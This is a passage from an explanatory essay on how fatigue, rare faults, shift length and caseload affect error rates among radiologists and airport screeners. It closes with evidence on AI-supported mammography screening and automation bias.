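If the estimates are right, long sessions reduce detection slightly. At the 150th position in a batch, a radiologist detects about 0.3 fewer cancers per thousand readings than at the 10th and raises 11 fewer false alarms, or very roughly 40 fewer for each cancer missed. The other radiologist may still catch that cancer. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70, but their model assumes a gradual change, so it couldn't have revealed a point at which performance suddenly drops. For breast MRI, which has more images per woman, *Optimising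 the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when trainees read more than 50 scans in one batch.

### Airport screeners

Airports test their screeners continually. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then tells the screener the result. This gives researchers a steady supply of known faults during real work, which medicine rarely has.

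Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, used these pictures to study the 20-minute rule at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group detected 85.5% of the planted pictures and the second 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection fell significantly only when bags came through quickly, as they did for about 15% of the images. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2019) also found no difference between people who took breaks and people who didn't.

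The field study is weaker evidence about a full hour than it seems, because the longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. The screeners said afterwards that it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes and that the ideal length was about 32. The study also had only 22 participants, so a small decline could have gone undetected.

A much larger study did find that detection fell as the session went on. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted pictures seen by 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The decline was tiny, though it was faster when screeners had more bags to get through. Screeners typically detected 87% of the pictures, and the rate was about 0.3 percentage points lower for a screener who had been working one standard deviation longer than average. Moving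 the same screeners from the noisy checkpoint to a quiet room raised detection by 1.14 points, and the differences between individual screeners were larger than either effect.

The pace of work can matter much more than this. Buser and colleagues describe a study at another airport in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 bags a minute detected 94% of the planted pictures at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Screeners with a slower flow of bags showed no decline.

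### What makes a decline more likely

Detection declines most steeply when a fault is visible only briefly and a machine sets the pace, as with radar screens, Mackworth's clock and the CT scans that scrolled by themselves. The decline is also worse when items arrive quickly, and when reviewers must compare each item with a standard they remember instead of one they can see alongside it.

The mammogram readers worked under almost the opposite conditions. The image stayed on the screen until they decided, they chose their own breaks, and they were experts who cared about finding cancer. Choosing when to stop may itself help, since the airport screeners who could do so reported being more engaged than those who kept to 20-minute sessions.

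We can't tell how much each of these protections contributes, because the field studies didn't vary them one at a time. Training alone evidently isn't enough, because the radiologists and radiology trainees who read the chest CT scans still declined steeply with no control over the speed. We also can't conclude much about the tenth hour of a shift from two calm hours at a screen.

### Why people miss more when faults are rare

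A mammogram reader spends most of a session finding nothing, because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. This rarity could cause even an alert reader to miss cancers. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for targets in a simulated baggage check miss a larger share of them when 1% of the images contain a target than when 50% do. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, lowering only the prevalence raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30 or 40%.

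Volunteers in a laboratory may not care much about finding a pretend weapon. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) therefore tested radiologists at a large hospital in Boston. Over nine months, the researchers slipped the mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

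In their ordinary work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a later test where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. The false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the later test, and seven were found by all six, so these cancers were visible to someone who expected to see them.

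The clinic and the test differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists had interruptions, a backlog and real patients, while the test was a quiet task with no consequences. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder when a patient's health depends on it, which would make the miss rate lower in the clinic than in the test. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for interruptions or haste. A cleaner experiment is hard to arrange because radiologists would notice if the prevalence in a real clinic rose to 50%, and a laboratory study at 1% would require them to read thousands of healthy women's mammograms.

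In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported finding no prevalence effect when radiologists looked for various abnormalities on chest X-rays, with prevalence ranging from 2 to 28%. This conflicts less than it seems to with studies that did find an effect, because Gur's group measured how well the radiologists could separate abnormal X-rays from normal ones at every possible threshold. That measure is meant to stay the same if people only become more or less willing to flag things. When they re-analysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had moved.

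Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider literature when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices'. The average is probably too high, since small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

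The shift was also larger when experiments gave people feedback after every item on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. People who check a chatbot's answers seldom find out whether they were right, so their threshold may rise less than these experiments suggest. In some tasks without feedback, people even shift the opposite way. When they sort single items into categories with unclear boundaries and one category becomes rare, they start to put more borderline items into it.

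### Two decisions in every search

The usual explanation for the prevalence effect is the multiple-decision model, which Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes search under this model as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The searcher picks out a suspicious item and decides whether it is the target. If they decide it isn't, they choose whether to keep looking or answer that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they decide that an item is the target, and they stop looking sooner.

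A simple model shows the effect of the first change. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is, expressed as a score. Scores average 0 for sound items and 2 for faulty ones, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, here 2, is called d-prime and measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones. The reviewer flags every item that scores above the threshold. The table applies this model to 1,000 items, of which 20 are faulty.

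| Threshold | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 3 | 155 | 159 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% | 17 | 1 | 18 |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 2 triples the number of misses, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and alert as before. It also cuts total mistakes by four fifths. If half of the items were faulty, the same move would increase total mistakes from 159 to 261. A reviewer whose only goal is to be right as often as possible should therefore raise the threshold when faults are rare. With 2% of items faulty, they should raise it to about 3, where they miss five faults out of six.

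This behaviour is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. In the example, going from 1 to 2 avoids about 20 false alarms for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile only if one missed fault does less harm than 20 false alarms.

The second change, giving up sooner, makes a reviewer miss any fault in the part of an item they didn't reach, whatever their threshold. This may explain some of the misses in the Boston results. If the radiologists' d-prime had stayed the same and only their threshold had moved, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% should have come with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, but misses rose to 30%. Giving up early could account for the rest, but so could the other differences between the clinic and the test, or chance, since there were only 50 women of each kind.

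In the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same two changes happen during a reading session. After dozens of normal mammograms in a row, readers expect the next one to be normal too, so they finish sooner and recall fewer women. This would explain why the English readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms without missing significantly more cancers. They may have started with such a low threshold for recall that most of the women they stopped recalling had only the faintest signs.

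The explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by changing the prevalence partway through a real session. If it is right, rest breaks will not correct a reviewer's drifted threshold. In the laboratory, a short burst of items with many targets, along with feedback, led people to flag more readily even after targets became rare again. Workplaces can apply this by planting known faults among the real ones, as airports do.

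## Do errors rise with long shifts and heavy caseloads, and should work be capped?

England's breast screeners read for an hour or two and stopped when they liked, but a hospital radiologist on call may have to read for twelve hours, as fast as the scans arrive. The best-known evidence that such work causes errors is Tarek Hanna and colleagues' 2018 analysis of 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans for distant hospitals. They traced 4,294 major discrepancies, which were serious faults in a first report confirmed by a panel, to the shifts in which they happened. Shifts with a discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for shifts overall. The discrepancies happened nine hours into the shift on average, with a peak between the tenth and twelfth hours.

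Both comparisons could have produced much the same results even if every radiologist had stayed equally accurate throughout. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton take the results as evidence that long shifts and high volumes are both associated with more errors, and radiologists who want limits on their work cite them too.

### Busy shifts have more chances of error

Suppose a radiologist works equal numbers of quiet shifts, with 20 scans, and busy shifts, with 180. She misreads one scan in a thousand on both, so she is no worse at her job when busy. Her busy shifts still produce nine times as many errors on average, because they contain nine times as many scans. Her shifts average 100 scans, but her shifts with an error average about 164.

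The same calculation works for Hanna's data. If every examination carries the same small risk, the chance that a shift contains an error is proportional to the number of examinations in it. The average size of the shifts with an error then depends only on the mean and standard deviation of all the shifts, which were 67.6 and 60.24:

(67.6² + 60.24²) / 67.6 ≈ 121

This is a calculation from the published figures, not one of Hanna's results. It slightly overstates the expected average because a shift with several errors counts only once. A constant error rate would therefore produce an average of 121 or a little less, and the researchers observed 119. Their volume finding gives no sign that radiologists made more errors per examination when they were busy, but it doesn't rule this out, since busy shifts may have contained easier scans.

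The objection also applies to smaller studies. *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023) compared shifts at one American hospital. Radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans in shifts with a known error and 34.1 in the others. If the error rate per scan were constant, the shifts with errors would still average about 44 scans, which accounts for most of the gap.

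Ömer Kasalak and colleagues in Groningen instead compared each radiologist's workload with their own usual level. They collected 49 CT reports from office hours that were later corrected. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that the radiologists' workload was 121% of normal on the days of those errors. This comparison removes differences between fast and slow readers, but a busy day still offers more chances of error than a quiet one. If a radiologist's workload typically varied from day to day by 46% of its average, a constant error rate would give exactly 121%. In 15 of the 49 cases, the workload was below normal. Errors did not increase towards the end of the day, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023) notes that the data showed no sign of fatigue.

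### Errors per scan

Dividing the errors by the number of scans avoids this problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* for 16 radiologists at an American teaching hospital who read CT and MRI scans of the brain, spine and neighbouring areas. Between 2014 and 2020 their department recorded 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. The researchers then sorted the shifts by caseload in three ways.

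| Grouping | Scans in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 26 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Three groups | 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
| Four groups | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The error rate on shifts of 67 to 90 scans was 2.26 times the rate on shifts of 19 or fewer. That is 126% higher, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as "226% higher". By the paper's figures, limiting every shift to 19 scans could cut the error rate from 2.36 to 1.34, a reduction of 43%. The paper gives the reduction as 57%, which is the share of errors that would remain.

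Even with the sums corrected, a doubling is a large difference, and the extra chances of error on busy shifts can't explain it. The same department's matched study of reading times, described earlier, also avoids this problem. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that errors in that study were also associated with higher caseloads.

The cutoffs where the error rate seems to jump are much less reliable. Ivanovic and colleagues arrived at 19 and 26 by trying every possible set of cutoffs and keeping the ones that separated the groups most clearly. This method will find a cutoff even if errors rise smoothly, and it tends to exaggerate the difference on either side. The increase from the lowest group to the 20–28 group was not statistically significant. The drop above 90 scans is probably due to chance, since few shifts had that many.

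The comparison also doesn't account for how hard the scans were or how long the shifts lasted. Evening shifts at this hospital lasted six hours and some weekend shifts lasted twelve, so 26 scans might mean a rushed pace on one shift and a comfortable pace on another. The researchers suspect that busy shifts included more simple scans, such as normal CT scans of the head. If so, the true effect of a heavy caseload is larger than it appears in the table. It could also be smaller, if the busiest shifts brought in sicker patients. The department found only a fraction of its errors, through corrected reports and by having radiologists recheck three randomly chosen scans each time they were on duty.

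This is the best evidence that radiologists make more errors per scan on busy shifts, but it comes from one specialist department and does not establish 26 scans a day as an exact safe limit.

### The last hours of a long shift

Hanna's finding about late errors raises a similar question, because it doesn't adjust for the number of scans read in each hour. If hospitals sent more scans towards the end of a shift, more errors would happen then even if the error rate stayed the same.

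The finding is also suspiciously strong. The median error came ten hours into the shift, and the middle half of the errors fell within a span of two hours. If radiologists on a twelve-hour shift read at a steady pace, their error rate in those two hours would have to be about five times their rate in the other ten. No other study found an effect nearly that large. Something besides declining accuracy, such as a late rush of scans, probably contributed.

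Ruutiainen and colleagues counted the scans in each part of the shift. In *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, they examined 8,062 reports that residents (doctors training as radiologists) wrote on twelve-hour night shifts in 2010. Qualified radiologists reviewed every report and found 79 major errors. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

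| Hours into the shift | Reports | Major errors | Errors per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 560 | 4 | 7 |
| 2–4 | 1,223 | 12 | 10 |
| 4–6 | 1,798 | 13 | 7 |
| 6–8 | 1,583 | 12 | 8 |
| 8–10 | 1,610 | 12 | 7 |
| 10–12 | 1,185 | 23 | 19 |

The error rate changed little for ten hours and then more than doubled. After adjustment for the type of scan, the kind of patient and the number of scans in the shift, the odds of an error were still 1.94 times as high in the last two hours (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). Haste doesn't explain the increase, since the residents wrote fewer reports in those hours than in the middle of the night. The number of scans in the shift made no difference.

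The result is based on only 23 errors by ten residents, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because the eleventh hour of these shifts always fell near dawn, when people's body clocks make them least alert. Ruutiainen and colleagues could not separate the effect of long hours from that of the time of day.

Studying daytime work separates the two, and the decline there looks smaller. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) gave 40 radiologists and residents the same 60 sets of bone X-rays before and after a day of ordinary work. Half of the sets contained a fracture. The chance that a reader would find a randomly chosen fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy bone was 88.5% before work and 85.2% after.

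This measure ignores shifts in the decision threshold, so the drop means Krupinski's readers got slightly worse at the task itself. She told Diagnostic Imaging that the drop was small, about 4%, and that 40 readers were barely enough to detect it.

Two follow-up tests suggest that experience protects against the effects of fatigue. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, tested 22 radiologists and 22 residents on chest CT scans that scrolled past at a fixed speed. Overall accuracy fell after a day's work, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the residents fell from 79% to 75% while the qualified radiologists did as well as in the morning. In the other test, 20 radiologists who had already worked eight hours looked for major fractures on CT scans of badly injured patients. They scored 0.945, and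 20 comparable readers who hadn't worked that day scored 0.944. All three tests used scans with far more abnormalities than a clinic would see, which may have kept tired readers alert.

Error rates can rise and fall during the day. In one hospital's records of 252 major errors on abdominal CT scans, the error rate, adjusted for the number of scans each hour, rose from 9 am to noon, fell until 4 pm, and then rose again. Fatigue that builds at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, but interruptions or changes in the kinds of scan could.

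### Night shifts

Hanna and colleagues tested the effect of night work more directly in a small experiment. Twelve radiologists and residents looked for fractures on 20 X-rays after a day shift and again after a night shift. Their accuracy score was 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift. Both shifts lasted nine hours, so shift length can't explain the difference.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports that the readers also spent longer on each case after the night shift, 35.9 seconds compared with 24.8 after the day shift, and took longer to first look at the fracture. They did worse despite spending 45% more time, so letting sleepy reviewers set their own pace may not be enough to protect accuracy. Only five of the 20 X-rays were normal, too few to say much about false alarms.

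The effect was smaller in real night work. Anika Patel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona studied 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis read by 32 fellows, who had finished basic radiology training and were learning a speciality. An experienced specialist reread every scan within ten hours. According to DOTmed, the fellows made 44 errors in 2,195 daytime scans (2%) and 240 in 7,895 night-time scans (3%).

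The stage of the shift mattered about as much as the time of day. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) reports that the error rate rose from 1.1% in the first half of day shifts to 2.6% in the second, and from 2.5% to 3.7% on night shifts. The fellows had less to do at night, so a heavier caseload doesn't explain the higher error rate then (*Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*, Radiology Business). But ten of the 32 fellows made fewer errors at night than by day, so a rule that kept everyone off nights would also remove people who are good at them.

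A later study of a company that reads scans remotely found even smaller differences. In *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams*, Pearson reports major discrepancies in 0.15% of advanced scans read by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the rates were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. The researchers suggest saving advanced scans for the daytime where possible. If the hour alone causes the difference, this would prevent about eight known errors for every 10,000 advanced scans moved from overnight to daytime. But doctors order scans at night mostly for patients who can't wait, and those patients' scans may be harder to read.

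Other hospitals have found no harm from night work. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,338 emergency reports written by 14 junior radiologists during 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts at a Shanghai hospital. Senior radiologists checked every report before release. They made corrections that could affect treatment in 25.1% of daytime reports and 21.9% of night-time reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correction rate also fell during each shift.

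| Period | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8–11 am | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11 am–4 pm | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 8 pm–2 am | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 2–8 am | 10.3 | 19.0% |

These figures could mean that the junior radiologists did better as their workload eased. They'd also had at least 24 hours off before each night shift, which may have helped. But the seniors worked the same hours, and if they got tired too, they would have missed more of the juniors' mistakes. The correction rate would then have fallen even if the reports were getting worse. Wu and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they treated a report as correct once a senior had approved it. Oddly, the juniors with 13 years' experience needed more corrections than those with four or fewer, which also suggests that the rate partly measures something other than mistakes.

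Aquino and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in children's radiology. Radiologists' colleagues flagged the most reports from 5 to 10 pm and the fewest from 10 pm to 7 am, even though radiologists handled the most scans per hour overnight. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts, but that comparison involved only 99 errors. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, the staff who take X-rays and give a first opinion on them had almost 50% more work in each successive shift of the day, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

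These studies suggest that radiologists make somewhat more errors late in long night shifts, with estimates ranging from no increase to a doubling. The studies that found the largest increases mostly had few readers, and the one that found no increase relied on people who may have been tired themselves to check the work of tired readers.

### Limits that already exist

Several professions have set numerical workload limits anyway. The table lists these limits, along with the caseload limit that Ivanovic and colleagues propose, and shows the average time per item that each would allow.

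| Limit | Status | Average time per item at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 CT or MRI scans an hour, including at most 2 complex ones | British guidance, 2012 | 10 minutes |
| 4 examinations an hour | Japanese guidance, 2022 | 15 minutes |
| 19–26 CT or MRI scans a shift | Proposal by Ivanovic and colleagues | 21–28 minutes in a nine-hour shift |
| 100 cervical smear slides a day | United States law | just under 5 minutes |
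| 20 minutes of X-ray viewing before a change of task | European airport security | no limit |

Ivanovic and colleagues report the British and Japanese figures and say that the American College of Radiology has no such guideline. A British radiologist who read six scans an hour for nine hours would finish 54, twice the highest caseload that Ivanovic and colleagues consider safe. The guidance can't rest on a known point at which errors start to rise, because ten years after the British recommendation, a group of radiologists and vision scientists reviewed the research and concluded that nobody knew how many scans a person could read in a given period without losing accuracy.

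The American limit on smear slides grew out of a 1987 Wall Street Journal report that laboratories were missing cervical cancers because technicians, some of them paid by the slide, read too many. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. The resulting regulations allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require at least eight hours to read that many.

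The scandal was good evidence for having a limit, but it couldn't show how the risk at 100 slides compared with the risk at 80 or 120. In the slide-screening experiment described earlier, misses nearly doubled at 3.7 minutes per slide, which suggests that people screening the legal maximum can't work much faster without missing more. But the technologists in that experiment had help from an automated system, so their times don't apply directly to slides that people read unaided.

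The airport rule is based on laboratory studies of attention, and the field studies described earlier give it little support. It also doesn't cover how quickly bags arrive, so a supervisor could follow it exactly and still give screeners too little time for each bag.

Radiology has no evidence-based schedule for night work. Aquino and colleagues cite advice from other fields to limit night shifts to nine hours, leave at least 11 hours between them and schedule no more than three in a row. Children's hospitals with dedicated night teams most often use seven nights in a row followed by two weeks off. Radiologists on that schedule are more likely to expect to stay in the job than those who get only one week off, but this doesn't show which schedule leads to fewer errors.

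### Should radiologists have a cap?

Ivanovic and colleagues think shifts should be capped. Their department first evened out the most extreme shifts without asking anyone to work more often, and they eventually want to keep every shift within 19 to 26 scans. They point to a survey in which the heads of 42 academic neuroradiology divisions gave similar figures, with a mean optimum of 25 to 33. Errors are also expensive, with a median award of about $2.9 million to patients who won malpractice cases in this speciality in 2019. Meanwhile, the on-call workload rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020 at the hospital studied in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*.

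The 2022 reviewers disagreed. They accepted that accuracy must fall above some workload, but argued that a limit set without good evidence could do more harm than no limit. Hospitals would still have to get the scans read. If each radiologist reads more slowly, the working day gets longer, and if the day is also capped, some patients wait. A single limit would also be too low for some radiologists and too high for others, and it would count a simple head scan the same as a scan of a patient with multiple injuries.

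Limits on trainee doctors' hours are a discouraging precedent for capping work. New York limited trainees to 80 hours a week in 1989, and the rest of the United States followed in 2003. Bertrand Bell, who led the New York commission, later wrote that the number came from informal reasoning on his porch. Trainees slept better under the rule, but a combined analysis of the research found no uniform benefit to patients. One suspected reason is that shorter shifts mean more handovers between doctors. Radiologists hand over fewer patients halfway through treatment than ward doctors do, so this problem should be smaller for them.

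The reviewers are right that nobody has found the threshold. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports that even the earlier caseload study's researchers, who support caps, say formal research to define safe numbers is lacking. The lack of research doesn't settle whether to cap work, because leaving caseloads uncapped is also a choice made without evidence. Employers who let caseloads double usually don't measure the results. If errors rise gradually, there may be no threshold to find, and it would be more useful to estimate how many errors a given reduction in caseload would prevent and what it would cost.

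The figures from Ivanovic and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors a cap would prevent. If a department cut its caseload from 52 scans a shift to 26, it would need about 38 shifts to read 1,000 scans instead of 19. If the difference in error rates is entirely due to caseload, the cut would prevent 0.85 recorded errors per 1,000 scans, or one for every 22 or 23 extra shifts. The benefit could be much larger, because the department records only a fraction of its errors. If the true error rate is 3–5%, as estimates for everyday radiology suggest, and unrecorded errors fall in the same proportion, the cut would prevent one error for every one or two extra shifts.

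Whether a cap is worth paying for therefore depends heavily on errors that nobody has counted. It also depends on having extra radiologists, because without them patients would wait longer. Hospitals could get better error estimates by randomly assigning radiologists different caseloads for a few months and having rested colleagues reread a sample of each group's scans.

Evening out the busiest shifts requires no extra staff and targets the shifts with the highest recorded error rates. Moving difficult, non-urgent scans out of the last two hours of a night shift is similarly cheap, and Ruutiainen's results give a reason to try it. A strict limit of 26 scans would cost much more, and the evidence for that exact number is weaker because it comes from 16 radiologists at one hospital.

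## What happens when radiologists read with an AI's help?

Some hospitals that can't hire more radiologists now use AI to reduce the work each scan requires. The software can mark suspicious spots on an image, score each case so that a second person reads only the riskiest ones, or draft a report for a radiologist to correct. The radiologist still decides, but part of the job becomes checking the AI's output.

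An AI's marks on an image don't reliably save time, because they give the reader more to look at. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which radiologists took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 with it, while their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a British test in which readers took 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 on cases with four or more.

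AI can help radiologists read chest X-rays faster, but in one large study it saved time only on X-rays where it found nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes this study of 18,680 X-rays, in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. On the X-rays where the AI found nothing, the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Radiologists therefore spent less time on the X-rays where the AI may have overlooked something.

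Scoring saves time differently. It doesn't have to make any single reading faster, because it reduces the number of readings.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether most women could safely have one reader plus an AI instead of the usual two. Four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

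In the AI group, a commercial program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Risk score | Readers | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score only |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious spots |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious spots |
| Highest 1% or so | Two | The same, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

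Readers saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. About 7% of the women scored 10, so two readers read their images.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, once they could count the cancers that had appeared within two years of screening. The table combines both reports.

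| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, a 44% reduction. That count doesn't include time per reading, and the trial's radiologists may have spent longer on each one. But AI-supported readings would have to take almost 80% longer than ordinary ones to cancel out the saving. At the 35 to 76 seconds that British readers take per mammogram, the reduction would save roughly 470 to 1,020 hours.

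Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI support wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may help the women, but some of the cancers may never have caused harm. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade. However, the trial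 found no increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

MASAI is good evidence that most women don't need a second human reader if an AI has scored their mammograms. It is weaker evidence that moving human time to the high-risk cases improves detection, because readers also saw the AI's scores and marks. A trial that used the AI only to choose who got a second reader would separate these effects.

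The researchers wanted the scores to change how radiologists read, expecting low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They were deliberately using the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies that effect, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that setting aside half of all mammograms would raise cancer prevalence among the rest only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. The MASAI radiologists gave a second reading to a much smaller group, in which cancer was presumably far more common.

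The radiologists also didn't always follow the software. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest scores. Nearly all the radiologists had read mammograms for more than five years, so less experienced readers might have deferred to the software more.

### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

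| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The harm in practice is probably smaller than in the experiment, mainly because 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points compared with a right one. Their overall accuracy would therefore be 18 points lower with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time than with one that was always right, but only 1.2 points lower with an AI that was wrong 2% of the time. This assumes that radiologists would trust both AIs equally. They might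 well trust the better one more, in which case each wrong suggestion could do more harm than it did in the test.

The table also doesn't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap between its columns comes from correct suggestions helping them rather than incorrect ones misleading them. And a rating in the neighbouring category counted as an error even if it would have led to the same care.

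A more recent British experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Readers caught 71% of the 14 cancers the AI missed when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images when using the AI.

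By contrast, readers became more accurate on 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21%. They may have taken a mark with a low suspicion score as reassurance. They may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

These results are compatible with MASAI, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose the AI's marks raise a reader's sensitivity from 75% to 85% on the cancers it finds, and the lack of marks lowers sensitivity from 71% to 39% on those it misses. Only the second pair of figures comes from the British study. If the AI misses 10 cancers in every 100, the reader detects about nine more of the cancers it finds and about three fewer of those it misses. If it misses 35 in 100, as in that study's test set, the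 reader gains six or seven detections and loses about 11. With these numbers, the AI helps as long as it misses fewer than about 24% of cancers. Automation bias could therefore have occurred in MASAI without cancelling the benefit.

Experience may protect people better against a false mark than against a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI falsely marked some healthy vessels. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but in only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 63% of readings both with and without AI. These figures rest on only 30 readings in each group. A false mark shows readers what to check, so they can use their experience to reject it. When the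 AI misses a cancer, nothing prompts them to look again, and the British readers missed many such cancers despite their experience.

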